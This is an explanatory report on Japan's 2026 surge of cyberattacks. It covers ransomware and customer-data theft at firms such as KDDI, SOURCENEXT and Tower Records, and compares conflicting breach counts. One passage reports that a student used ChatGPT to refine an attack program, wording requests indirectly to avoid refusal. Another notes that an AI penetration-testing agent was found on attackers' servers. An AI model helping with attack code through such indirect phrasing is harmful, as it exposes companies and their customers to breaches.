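# Japan's 2026 surge of cyberattacks on major companies

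## What happened in Japan in 2026?

In 2026 a wave of cyberattacks hit companies in Japan, including retailers, transport operators, financial firms, cloud providers, manufacturers and energy companies. The Japanese IT company Macnica counted 119 attacks by 6 October, 68% of them since July, according to Martins's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026). Intruders reached tens of millions of customer records, though one person may have several. Other attacks stopped work. A food logistics company lost the system that ran 17 of its sites, and a prefecture's websites went offline. By November one third of Japanese firms had suffered an attack during the year, either on their own systems or on those of an outside service provider, according to a Reuters survey in AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit a third of Japan firms or their service providers* (2026).

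### Timeline

Companies often disclose a break-in days or weeks after it happens, so some dates below are when a company discovered an attack and others are when the public learned of it.

- 15 February: Advantest (2026), a maker of chip-testing equipment, detected an intrusion, and four days later it announced that the intruder appeared to have used ransomware.
- 6 March: Unauthorised access at a large maker of electronic components became public with Murata's *Notice Regarding Unauthorized Access to Our IT Environment* (2026).
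- 27 April: The company put the personal data at risk at about 88,000 cases in Murata's *Notice Regarding Unauthorized Access to Our IT Environment (Third Update)* (2026). Production had continued as normal.
- 17 June: The telecom operator KDDI confirmed an attack on an email system that it runs for internet providers. The intruders had reached 12.2 million email addresses and 7.6 million passwords, according to Jiji Press' *12 M. Email Addresses, 7 M. Passwords Breached in KDDI Cyberattack* (2026).
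- 30 June: SecurityWeek reported that hackers had entered the customer portal of the insurer Aflac Japan several times between 15 and 25 June. The breach affected 4.38 million people.
- 13 July: Nichirei, a frozen-food maker, disconnected its systems after an attack, and four days later SecurityWeek described a gradual restart.
- 31 July: The government adopted a policy on detecting threats early, as reported in Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection* (2026).
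- 15 September: SecurityWeek reported the theft of personal information on about 240,000 people from the government's own Digital Agency.
- September: Intruders took data on some 6.6 million accounts at Times Car, which rents out shared cars, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*.
- 1 October: New legal powers came into force that let the government stop attackers from using their tools, Stanciuc reported.
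- 5 and 6 October: A university, a discount chain, a restaurant group, a market-research firm and a brokerage all disclosed attacks or possible leaks, as listed in Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026).
- 7 October: IDC Frontier, a cloud company owned by SoftBank, reported a ransomware attack. The outage reached 495 companies and local governments, according to Stanciuc.
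- 8 October: JPCERT/CC (2026), Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, issued an alert about a series of incidents.
- 9 October: Masaaki Taira, who heads the cybersecurity headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space", Martins reported.
- 19 October: The first public evidence appeared that attackers had used AI tools.
- 20 October: SecurityWeek reported the theft of 1.8 million records from the newspaper publisher Nikkei.
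- 28 October: The government disclosed a breach of an official website for electricity and gas trading information, according to Anderson, O'Neill and Gale (2026), in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses*.
- 29 October: SecurityWeek reported the theft of 2.6 million records from So-net, an internet provider owned by Sony.
- 6 November: The government announced its emergency measures, the subject of SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).
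- 9 November: SecurityWeek reported that a breach at the online shop Iris Plaza might have exposed data on 7.7 million customers.
- Late November: The space agency JAXA disclosed that an attacker had reached satellite data and user information, according to Japan Today's *Cyberattacks hamper Asia Inc, from factory floors to IPO plans*.
- Around the start of December: An attack on the software company WHI Holdings upset the timetable for its stock-market listing, Japan Today reported.
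- 1 December: The cinema chain 109 Cinemas disclosed a possible intrusion. It later stopped selling new tickets for 4 to 6 December, according to an online register of Japanese breaches, 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表's *109シネマズのシステムへの不正アクセスの可能性*.
- 5 December: News came that every 109 Cinemas location would close on 8 and 9 December, the subject of 埼玉新聞's *１０９シネマズ全館８、９日休館* (2026), a report in a regional newspaper.

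### Ransomware and the theft of customer data

One of the two main forms of attack was ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking it. The attackers first get into the network and look for the machines that the rest of the business depends on. The security company Trend Micro explains in *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025), its review of that year's incidents, that in the last year or two attackers have targeted the platforms that host a company's core systems, because a firm that cannot work at all is under more pressure to pay. They often copy the files before locking them so that they can also threaten to publish them. The damage to the firm is mostly lost business. Tokiha Industry, a regional supermarket chain that disclosed a ransomware attack in March 2025, could not offer all its usual payment methods for more than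 two months.

Intruders can copy a customer database without locking any systems, so the company may keep operating without noticing the theft. On 5 October 2026, the owner of the barbecue chain Yakiniku King announced that more than 10 million pieces of customer information, including email addresses and phone numbers, had leaked from the system behind its smartphone app. The leak affected almost the whole membership. The restaurants could stay open, and Xinhua reported no confirmed misuse of the data, but the company still faced an investigation, an apology to nearly every registered customer, and the risk that somebody would use the data for fraud. In a theft disclosed the same day by the market-research firm GMO Research & AI, somebody had already exchanged members' reward points worth about 2.9 million yen (roughly $18,000) for Amazon gift card codes.

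The two forms overlap, and it is often unclear from a company's first announcement which one it has suffered. Japanese firms tend to start by reporting "unauthorised access", which means only that someone entered a computer system without permission. Trend Micro found that this was the most common label in 2025 and noted that firms use it while the details are still unknown. The theme-park operator Huis Ten Bosch, for example, first announced unauthorised access in 2025 and later called the same event ransomware. Some extortion cases involve no ransomware. At the energy company Enecloud, someone misused an access key to the firm's cloud storage and deleted the files.

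### Four terms

KDDI's intruders used a vulnerability in another company's software that KDDI had built into its email system. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. SecurityWeek called this one a zero-day, which means that attackers were using it before the software's maker had a fix, so even a company that had installed every available update could be exposed.

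KDDI is an example of a shared supplier, a firm whose cloud, email, messaging or customer-contact service many other organisations use, so that one breach reaches them all. Five internet providers relied on the KDDI email system, according to The Record's *Japanese insurer, brewer, manufacturer and telecom disclose cyber breaches*, and their customers had to change passwords because of a break-in at a company many of them had no contract with. A breach can also pass through several companies. In October 2025 ransomware hit Laurel Bank Machines, which makes an AI data-entry tool used by a contractor called Nihon Aspect Core. Organisations including Nomura Securities, Hiroshima Bank and Keio University had passed work to that contractor or to one of its clients, and all of them announced possible leaks, although Trend Micro put the number of items at no more than about 50 in each case. Incidents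 that began at another organisation were already common in 2025, accounting for 111 of the 559 that Trend Micro collected for that year, more than any other point of entry.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester looks for ways in, tries known flaws and sees how far they can get once inside. Criminals do much the same without permission, so software written for testers works equally well for them.

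Some of that software now contains an AI agent, a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) connected to software tools so that it can plan and carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent can scan a server, read the result and choose what to try next. Investigators found one such agent, a Chinese-developed penetration-testing tool called ARTEX, on servers used against South Korean banks and Japanese firms.

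### Before the wave

Two ransomware attacks in the autumn of 2025 had already disrupted businesses beyond the companies attacked. The brewer Asahi took its distribution system offline at the end of September and returned to taking orders by telephone. The attack also halted some production, delayed product launches and may have exposed more than 1.5 million records. Trend Micro noted that it affected production at competing companies. In October, ransomware struck Askul, an online retailer that also runs logistics for other businesses. The household-goods chain Muji and the department-store company Sogo & Seibu could no longer sell online, according to Claims Journal's *Japanese Companies Brace for More Attacks as Cybercrimes Climb*. Askul did not begin to restore its operations in earnest until early December, and SecurityWeek reported that 700,000 records were compromised.

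Many in the security industry had thought Japan was partly protected from cyberattacks. Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security firm S&J, told Claims Journal that limited English and a slow move to digital work had unintentionally protected Japanese companies. He said ransomware gangs often passed them over because many companies did not know how to pay in cryptocurrency. He compared the attacks of 2025 to an infectious disease that had finally reached the Galapagos. The protection was never complete, since ransomware had stopped the port of Nagoya in 2023 and a breach at the publisher Kadokawa had leaked data on more than 250,000 people in 2024. The barriers Miwa described make a company harder to extort, but they do little to prevent the theft of customer data, which requires no negotiation. By October 2026, the experts whom Anderson and colleagues consulted thought that AI agents and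 freely available hacking tools had also made the language barrier easier to overcome.

### Three claims about 2026

Three claims run through the coverage of these events, and any one of them could be wrong while the others hold.

One claim is that attacks themselves surged, not just announcements of them. Outsiders can't count attacks that victims keep quiet about, and Miwa told Japan Today in December that what becomes public is "only a tiny fraction of what's happening". If companies that once kept silent began disclosing attacks in the autumn of 2026, the reported totals would have risen even without more break-ins.

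Early reporting gives little support to the idea that the attacks were a single wave with a common attacker or method. The Record found no evidence that the breaches disclosed in June and early July were connected, and Xinhua found no sign of a common attack behind the disclosures of 5 and 6 October. But both reports appeared within days or weeks of the disclosures, when most of the investigations had barely begun.

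The most widely repeated claim about the attacks is that AI powered them. Anderson and colleagues opened their article with "an intense wave of AI-powered cyberattacks". "AI-powered" can mean that an agent carries out most stages of an attack (AI-driven) or that a person leads and uses AI for parts of the work (AI-assisted). AI-assisted attacks had occurred in Japan before 2026. According to press reports cited by Trend Micro, police arrested a high-school student over the attack on Kaikatsu Frontier, a company that disclosed a breach in January 2025. The student had written a program to automate the attack and used ChatGPT to revise it to get past the company's defences, wording the requests indirectly to avoid a refusal.

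## How many attacks were there?

Nobody has published a complete count. Martins reported 119 attacks by 6 October, a figure from a blog post by Macnica researcher 瀬治山, *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (2026). Two other security firms, Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and Secure Sky Technology, supplied information for the post.

All 119 incidents are leaks of personal data through web systems (websites and the programs and databases behind them). An incident counts only if it became public and a Japanese organisation ran the system. 瀬治山 leaves out ransomware and two kinds of web attack that seem to be the work of other groups: phishing aimed at hotel booking systems, and attempts to log in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen elsewhere. A breach at one supplier counts once, even if ten client companies announce it.

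The figure of 119 is too low as a total of cyberattacks on Japanese companies, and it leaves out most of the attacks that stopped work. It excludes the ransomware attack on Advantest in February and the one on IDC Frontier, which also became public a day too late to be counted.

The count also involves some judgement, because 瀬治山 included incidents that seemed to resemble the current series. Someone who learned what the series looks like from the summer's cases may find fewer matches in 2024 and 2025, which would exaggerate the rise. There is often little evidence for such a judgement, since 65 of the 81 incidents that became public from July on came with too little explanation to identify the kind of weakness the attackers used.

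### The change in July

瀬治山 found 62 incidents in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Martins gives 86 for 2025, but only 84 fits the post's total of 265 since January 2024.

The 81 incidents since July came over 14 weeks, an average of 5.8 a week. The other 38 came in the 26 weeks from January to June, an average of 1.5 a week, which is slightly below the 2025 average of 1.6. On this count, the whole increase came after June. If the earlier pace had continued, about 20 incidents would have become public between July and early October, instead of 81.

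These are dates of disclosure, so the figures cannot show exactly when the attacks picked up.

Attackers of Japanese websites used to target mainly online shops, where they could steal credit card numbers, but the recent victims that 瀬治山 lists include a library catalogue, a seat-reservation system for a sightseeing train and a booking system for a university's seminar house. In 11 of the 81 cases, the exposed data was limited to names, contact details and similar information, which is hard to turn into money on its own. The attackers seem to be collecting data indiscriminately. That would help explain how the number of cases could rise so quickly, since an attacker who will take any personal data has far more sites to choose from.

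### Other counts

The main official figure for ransomware is the National Police Agency's count of 123 cases from January to June, according to Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026). That was the highest half-year figure since the data began in 2020, but only seven more (6%) than a year earlier. Large companies accounted for 31 of the cases and small and medium-sized firms for about 60%, according to 春夏冬's *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先* (2026). Over half of the victims needed more than a month to recover, and nine had to suspend their entire business.

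The police figure stops on 30 June, just before web breaches took off, so comparing it with Macnica's doesn't show that ransomware stayed flat while web breaches soared. In the first half of the year, neither kind of attack had risen much. For the later months there is only a general statement from the National Cybersecurity Office, the government body that coordinates cyber defence. On 26 October it reported that web-system cases had surged that month and that ransomware was continuing at a high level, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Even the first-half police figure is open to question. The security firm S2W put Japanese ransomware damage in that half-year at about 1.6 times its earlier level, according to TECH+'s *日本のランサムウェア被害が約1.6倍に、S2Wが2026年上半期の脅威動向を公開* (2026). The police count depends on reports from victims, so it would miss attacks that companies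 dealt with privately.

A much larger figure has an unclear origin. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) states that companies had reported over 600 incidents by early October, more than in all of 2025, but does not say who counted them. A week earlier, *Japans Wirtschaft kämpft mit einer wachsenden Zahl von Cyberangriffen* (Ziegler, 2026) had made the same comparison with 2025. The most likely source is a running list of public announcements such as Trend Micro's, which had 559 entries for 2025, so a total just above 600 would have exceeded it. This is a guess based on the size of the numbers, and the figure deserves little weight until someone identifies who counted.

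At the other extreme, the Financial Times reported disruption at more than 20 companies, a figure that Martins repeats. The figure covers transport, retail, finance and cloud services, and is best read as a count of prominent cases.

The security firm ISR, which collects incidents from media reports, found 114 in October 2026, compared with an average of 30 a month over the previous six months, according to CloudGate UNO's *月間サイバー攻撃レポート 2026年11月（2026年10月の状況）* (2026). Organisations with more than 10,000 staff appeared 19 times in October, compared with five times in the previous six months combined. The Japanese Communist Party counted 447 published leaks or possible leaks from January to 23 October, including those at hospitals and public bodies, according to Shimbun Akahata's *個人情報漏えい３．３億件か* (2026).

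Companies must report data breaches to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, whose figures give the broadest view of them. Its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) records 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October. There were 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, which ended in March, according to Kyodo figures cited in 钱's *日本半年多来约2.6亿人次个人信息被泄露* (2026).

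JPCERT/CC, which takes many kinds of incident reports, received 12,932 from July to September, 8% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超 JPCERT/CC四半期報告*. But the number about websites altered without permission rose from 181 to 603.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macnica (瀬治山) | Published leaks of personal data through web systems | 1 January to 6 October | 119 |
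| National Police Agency (Jiji Press) | Ransomware cases | January to June | 123 |
| Not named (Sim and Teo) | "Corporate cyberincidents" | To early October | Over 600 |
| Financial Times (Martins) | Companies disrupted | To October | More than 20 |
| ISR (CloudGate UNO) | Incidents in media reports | October | 114 |
| Japanese Communist Party (Shimbun Akahata) | Published leaks and possible leaks | 1 January to 23 October | 447 |
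| Privacy regulator (Personal Information Protection Commission) | Companies' reports of unauthorised access to personal data | 1 April to 16 October | 2,094 |
| JPCERT/CC (春夏冬) | Incident reports of all kinds | July to September | 12,932 |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Most of the gap arises because Macnica counts incidents while the regulator counts reports. A break-in at a supplier is one incident, but it may produce many reports because the supplier and its client may both report it. Miyake law firm's *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (2025) describes companies that have to report one attack to the privacy regulator, the ministry responsible for their industry and the police. Adding the official figures together could therefore count the same attack more than once.

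Official statistics for 2025 record 7,190 acts of unauthorised access, 34.2% more than in 2024 (MLex, *Japan reports 34% jump in data breaches in 2025*, 2026). More than 85% of these targeted online banking or share-trading accounts. Breaking into one person's brokerage account adds one to the total, as does copying a company's whole customer database.

Each count also has gaps, some of them large. Financial and telecom companies generally report through their own ministries, so the privacy regulator's 2,094 omits them. For example, its June figures include no breach affecting more than 10 million people, although KDDI confirmed that month that intruders had reached 12.2 million email addresses. The research firm Tokyo Shoko Research covers listed companies and their subsidiaries, but not unlisted firms or public bodies (ScanNetSecurity, *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新*, 2026). It found a record number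 of leaks and losses from January to October. *2026年の個人情報漏えい、最大は佐川急便で約5,323万件 1～10月で過去最悪を更新【TSR調べ】* (今井, 2026) reports that ten of them involved at least 10 million records each. The regulator counted only six breaches affecting more than 10 million people, but over a shorter period and without finance or telecoms.

### More attacks, or more announcements?

Fuller detection and disclosure could have pushed up the counts of web and data breaches in three ways.

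A change in the law explains little of the surge. Companies already had to report known or suspected leaks if they were caused by unauthorised access, whatever their size, or affected more than 1,000 people, according to a leaflet for businesses, *個人データの漏えい等報告について*. Reporting was routine well before the surge. The regulator received 19,417 reports of breaches from all causes in the fiscal year to March 2026, fewer than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. A new duty began on 1 October 2026, too late to affect the numbers for July to September. It requires designated operators in 15 infrastructure sectors to tell the government about signs of an attack, as CloudGate UNO explains.

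Repeated announcements of the same breach are a more serious problem, and they have inflated Japanese figures before. Companies certified under Japan's privacy scheme, which is run by JIPDEC, reported 670 cases of unauthorised access in fiscal 2023 and 346 in fiscal 2024. JIPDEC's *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025) attributes the fall to a single shared system whose breach had hit several companies in fiscal 2023. Without those cases, the two years were about level.

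Something similar could have happened on a larger scale in October 2026. Sim and Teo report that a breach at one supplier, Arcadia, affected nearly 800 organisations. At least 111 were municipalities, which the regulator's figures exclude. But if many of the others filed reports, that one breach could account for a good part of the October total. The regulator does not say how many of its reports share a cause.

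CloudGate UNO attributes 31 of ISR's 114 October incidents to breaches at suppliers, contractors or other companies in the victim's group, compared with three in the previous six months. Excluding them as a rough correction leaves 83 incidents in October, nearly three times the earlier monthly average. Macnica's count needs little such correction because it counts each supplier breach once.

The third possibility is that companies looked harder. The regulator's monthly figures suggest that many did so in October:

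| Month of report, 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Over 1 million people affected | Number affected not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| October (to the 16th) | 830 | 22 | 197 |

Reports rose from an average of about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. The rise coincided with a burst of official warnings. The National Cybersecurity Office's *サイバー対応特設サイト* (2026) lists alerts from the privacy regulator on 7 October, the police on 8 October and several ministries and agencies on 9 October, including a request from the economy ministry for companies to share information. 瀬治山 also advised organisations on 7 October to search roughly the past month of their access logs for signs of intrusion, and further back if they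 found any. A company that followed this advice could have found out in October about a break-in from August. Reports from companies that did not yet know how many people were affected also jumped, which would be expected if companies were reporting as soon as they suspected something.

The October warnings cannot explain the earlier rise, though. Macnica's count ends on 6 October, the day before the first listed alert, and the weekly rate had already roughly quadrupled by then. News of other companies' breaches may have led some firms to check their systems, or to announce breaches they would once have reported only to the regulator. But reports to the regulator, which are compulsory, also rose each month from June to September.

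Reports to the regulator rose much less than Macnica's count. The regulator received 750 from July to September, 46% more than in the previous three months. Reports had already averaged 171 a month from April to June, well above the previous year's monthly average of 105, so on this wider measure the increase began before the summer. Both series can be right, because the regulator's covers every kind of unauthorised access to personal data, and a sharp increase in one kind has less effect on a large total. Some of the difference may also come from how 瀬治山 selected cases, or from companies being more willing to make breaches public.

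The attackers' behaviour may also have made their intrusions easier to detect. 瀬治山 describes intrusions that put a heavy load on the victim's system or triggered notifications to its customers, and suggests that these signs helped reveal so many cases. A quieter group could have stolen as much in 2025 with fewer victims noticing, in which case the actual number of thefts rose by less than the number of known ones.

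A few figures depend less on what victims choose to disclose. Jiji Press reported that police detected about 13,700 suspicious connection attempts a day in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, although these are mostly a sign of attackers looking for weak systems. The threefold rise in altered websites reported by JPCERT/CC is more relevant, since outsiders can sometimes see that a page has changed. The security firm LAC reported that server break-ins made up 52% of its emergency call-outs, according to *国内Web・アプリの情報漏えい公表119件、約7割が7月以降* (三村, 2026), but that share would also rise if other kinds of call-out became rarer. LAC also cites 119 web and app leaks, 81 of them since July, but its totals and cut-off date match Macnica's, so this is probably not an independent count.

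These figures make it likely that break-ins to web systems increased from July, though probably by less than the fourfold rise in Macnica's count. The October figures are much harder to interpret because the warnings, the log checks and the breaches at shared suppliers all came within the same few weeks.

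## Which companies were hit, and what did they lose?

The largest known losses were customer lists held by consumer businesses. The delivery company Sagawa Express had the biggest leak between January and October, about 53.23 million records, according to the Tokyo Shoko Research figures in 今井's article. The software seller SOURCENEXT may have lost 22.52 million, and Skyticket, Burger King, Tower Records and Yakiniku King each had totals above 10 million. Much of this data was names and contact details. Passwords, bank details and images of driving licences leaked less often, but each is more useful to a criminal. Manufacturers reported much smaller losses of personal data, although ransomware put some of their internal documents at risk.

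### Consumer businesses

SOURCENEXT, which sells security programs and software for printing New Year cards, announced its breach on 15 October, according to INTERNET Watch's *ソースネクスト、不正アクセスでパスワード含む会員の個人情報最大約2252万件が流出* (2026). On 13 November it published an outside investigator's interim findings, which appear in 日本時事新聞's *ソースネクスト、会員情報2252万件流出のおそれ* (2026). According to those findings, the intruders sent automated requests from several addresses to an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. They began extracting data between 4 and 5 a.m. on 9 October and received their last response at about 1:40 a.m. on 11 October. If they took all 22,519,960 records in those 45 hours, they collected about 500,000 an hour. SOURCENEXT noticed on 13 October, two days after the extraction ended.

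The data included names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, employers and passwords, though not every customer's record contained all of these. The system held no card numbers.

The passwords are the most serious part of the loss. SOURCENEXT had stored them encrypted, but the API could use the decryption key. The intruders never obtained the key, but the system gave them the passwords already decrypted, as a company spokesperson confirmed to 岡田 (2026), in *ソースネクスト、パスワードなぜ平文で流出*. Websites normally avoid this risk by storing a hash of each password, a scrambled value that the site can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. SOURCENEXT said its system was old and it had never moved to a modern hashing method. It declined to say whether it hashes the new passwords that customers have had to set.

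日本時事新聞 found that the company's two notices and its FAQ do not explain how it stored the passwords. A customer who read only those would not learn that the intruders had readable passwords.

Tower Records, a music retailer, did hash its passwords. It found an intrusion in its online shop and disclosed in November that attackers had taken data on about 11 million customers, according to SC Media's *Tower Records reports massive data breach affecting 11 million users* (2026). The preliminary findings divide the stolen data into three sets:

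- 10.2 million records with email addresses, membership numbers and hashed passwords
- 2.7 million records with names, birth dates, gender and postal codes
- 776,000 home addresses and phone numbers

Hashing slows an attacker but doesn't make the passwords safe, because the attacker can hash millions of common passwords and look for matches in the stolen list. A site can make this much harder by adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. The attacker then has to repeat the guesses for every customer. SC Media noted that Tower Records had not said whether it used a salt.

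Sim and Teo's list of the worst-hit companies also includes the travel booking site Skyticket, the hamburger chain Burger King, the karaoke chain Big Echo and Yakiniku King, whose app data leaked. Hackers also compromised an external cloud service used by the online shop Iris Plaza and may have stolen data on 7.7 million customers (Arghire, 2026, *Iris Plaza Breach May Have Exposed Data of 7.7 Million Customers*).

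A breach at the sportswear company New Balance Japan affected 3.7 million customers, according to *New Balance Japan data breach spills data on 3.7 million customers* (Fadilpašić, 1 December 2026). The lost data included hashed email addresses for 120,000 users. Hashing protects email addresses poorly because so many lists of addresses have already leaked, and anyone with such a list can hash each entry and look for matches.

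Many other consumer companies reported leaks or possible leaks. The convenience-store chain Lawson and the second-hand bookseller Bookoff reported leaks of customer data, according to Stanciuc. On 28 October, the discount retailer Don Quijote and the video game publisher Bandai Namco Entertainment said that intruders might have compromised personal data, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Two days later, Ryohin Keikaku (which runs Muji), the restaurant operator Matsuya Foods and the airline All Nippon Airways reported possible leaks.

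### Transport

In the two main transport cases, the railway company JR East lost 1.67 million customer email addresses, and Times Car lost data from about 6.6 million member accounts. The Times Car data included images of driving licences, which car-sharing companies collect to check that customers may drive. Stanciuc does not say how many of these accounts included a licence image.

### Internet providers, insurance and finance

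So-net, Sony's internet provider, confirmed on 27 October that someone had entered its member database. Three different totals appeared within two days. INTERNET Watch's *So-net、会員データベースへの不正アクセスで会員情報約214万件などが漏えい。一部退会者も含む* (2026) reported about 2.14 million member records, including some for former members. Markovic (2026), *Data breach at Sony-owned internet provider compromises 2.6 million customer records*, reported 2.58 million customers, and Kovacs (2026), *Hackers Steal 2.6 Million Records From Sony's Japanese ISP So-net*, reported 2.6 million records. The last two are the same number, rounded differently. The first is probably lower because it leaves out customers of Plala, a second internet service whose data was in the breach.

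For most So-net and Plala customers, the intruders took only a name, birth date and phone number. They also took 54,401 email passwords and 16 bank account records.

Sakura Internet, another internet company and a cloud provider to the government, disclosed unauthorised access to 583 rental-server accounts on 17 August. Two days later it said that an intrusion into its sales-management system might have affected up to 1.36 million accounts, including the original 583, according to MLex's *Japan's Sakura Internet says 1.36m customer accounts potentially affected by breach* (2026). The data at risk included names, email addresses, contract details and billing information.

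Intruders at the insurer Aflac Japan took the names, addresses and phone numbers of about 4.38 million policyholders. They also took details of the accounts that about 230,000 of these policyholders used to pay premiums, according to The Record. Sony Life Insurance was among the companies that reported a possible leak on 28 October.

The evidence is weaker for the GMO group's currency trading platform. Anderson and colleagues reported that hackers claimed in late October to have published a large amount of sensitive customer information from it. Hackers seeking money or attention have reason to exaggerate, so their claim alone does not establish how much data they had or whether it was real.

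### Industry and energy

Ransomware was more prominent among the manufacturers. Advantest reported that an intruder appeared to have used it in February. Ransomware attackers also broke into part of the network of Nidec Chaun Choung Technology, a Taiwanese subsidiary of the motor maker Nidec. A group called BlackField then claimed to have taken more than two terabytes of files, including employee, financial, manufacturing and legal records, and demanded $2 million. The Record could not verify the claim. Nidec acknowledged only a possible leak and said the damage was limited because the subsidiary runs a separate network.

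The brewer Sapporo also saw suspicious activity abroad, on the networks of the food and drink company Pokka in Singapore and Sleeman Breweries in Canada. It shut down the affected systems while it investigated whether anyone had stolen data. It found no effect on its operations in Japan.

Murata's breach put about 88,000 cases of personal data at risk, which is few by the standards of the consumer companies. But the number of personal records is a poor measure of harm to a manufacturer. If BlackField's claim is true, the purchasing and production files may matter more to Nidec than its employee records, though no national total of leaked personal data would include them.

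In the energy sector, intruders breached the official website for electricity and gas trading information.

### The largest losses side by side

The table leaves out suppliers such as KDDI, whose breaches exposed customers of other companies.

| Company | Made public in 2026 | Number | How the loss was described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa Express | By end of October | 53.23 million records | Leak | 今井 |
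| SOURCENEXT | 15 October | 22.52 million records | Possible leak, with theft of readable passwords confirmed | 日本時事新聞, 岡田 |
| Skyticket | By 16 October | 14.64 million records | Compromised | Sim and Teo |
| Burger King | By 16 October | 11.18 million records | Compromised | Sim and Teo |
| Tower Records | November | About 11 million customers | Theft (preliminary finding) | SC Media |
| Yakiniku King | 5 October | 10.78 million records | Leak | Sim and Teo |
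| Big Echo | By 16 October | 8.72 million records | Compromised | Sim and Teo |
| Iris Plaza | By 9 November | 7.7 million customers | Possible theft | Arghire |
| Times Car | September | 6.6 million accounts | Leak | Stanciuc |
| Aflac Japan | 30 June | 4.38 million policyholders | Theft | The Record |
| New Balance Japan | By 1 December | 3.7 million customers | Leak | Fadilpašić |
| So-net and Plala | 27 October | 2.58 million customers | Leak confirmed | Markovic |

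Adding up the numbers in this table would combine counts of records, accounts and customers, and would mix confirmed thefts with possible ones. The national totals also mix these categories.

### 68 million records in two weeks

On 13 October, News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* reported that more than 68 million personal records had potentially been exposed in a little over two weeks. It gave no source for this figure. The article accompanies a video report, so a broadcaster may have calculated the total.

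The total of 68 million is at least plausible. The disclosures by Skyticket, Burger King, Yakiniku King and Big Echo add up to 45.3 million, which would account for two thirds of it if all four fell within the period. The total depends heavily on the dates covered, since SOURCENEXT made its announcement two days after the article appeared, and its records alone would have raised the total by a third.

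The total of 68 million, equal to more than half of Japan's population, may count some people more than once. A customer of Yakiniku King, Burger King and Big Echo, for example, could appear three times. Duplicates can also occur within one company. Tower Records' three sets of stolen data add up to nearly 13.7 million records but cover only about 11 million customers, because some people appear in more than one set.

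Old accounts inflate the numbers further. SOURCENEXT expects that it won't be able to reach some people on its list because they registered so long ago, and So-net's database included former members. Some people may well have opened a second account after forgetting the first. Removing duplicates across companies would require comparing the stolen lists, which no company can do alone.

A total of "potentially exposed" records is an upper estimate of what intruders took from the companies it covers, because some of those records may not have been taken. A company may say that data "may have leaked" when it knows that an intruder reached a database but has no record of what they copied, or when the evidence of theft is much stronger. SOURCENEXT still describes its 22.52 million records as possibly leaked, although the investigation found that the number roughly matched what the intruders may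 have obtained, and the company has confirmed that readable passwords left its system. Iris Plaza's 7.7 million records may have been stolen in full, in part or not at all.

### 260 million people since April

The total from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, is better documented. It says companies' reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October covered about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population. The regulator counts people once for each breach that affects them.

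Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) blurs the distinction between records and individuals by referring to 260 million "records" in its headline and "individuals" in its summary, though it adds that the total is cumulative.

Double reporting by suppliers and their clients raises the total, as does including leaks that are only suspected. The figures also come from companies' first reports, which *Double Trouble* notes are due within three to five days of discovery. Sakura Internet's count rose from 583 accounts to 1.36 million in two days, so a first report can be far too low, and others will be too high.

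Other factors lower the total. In 310 of the 2,094 reports, the company did not yet know how many people the breach affected, so these reports presumably add nothing to it. The total also leaves out government, financial and telecom breaches.

A small number of companies probably account for most of the 260 million. Only 41 reports, about 2%, concerned more than a million people each. The 62 reports that concerned between 100,000 and a million people add at most 62 million to the total. Most of the remaining reports involved 100,000 people or fewer. The typical breach in the regulator's data is therefore far smaller than those in the table, and revising one or two of the largest could change the national total by tens of millions.

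### What criminals can do with the data

An email address is more useful to criminals when they know which company it came from. A criminal with JR East's list can pose as the railway in emails to 1.67 million people who are known to have dealt with it. Clumsy Japanese used to reveal many such messages as fake, but News On Japan reports that AI translation has made that warning sign less reliable.

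SOURCENEXT had a second, smaller leak in October through a contractor that sends its email. The leak exposed 142,669 email addresses with order dates and product names, but no passwords, customer names or home addresses. The company warned customers to expect fake order confirmations and refund notices, which are more convincing when they mention a real order.

A criminal can use a readable password to get into an account without tricking anyone. SOURCENEXT cancelled all its customers' passwords on 15 October, so the stolen ones no longer work on its own site. But many people use one password for several services, so an attacker can try each stolen email address and its password on shops, banks and social networks. SOURCENEXT told customers to change the password on any other service where they had used the same one. The 54,401 So-net email passwords may be more dangerous than the much larger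 set of names and phone numbers, because many websites let users reset a forgotten password by email, and whoever controls the mailbox can often take over the other accounts.

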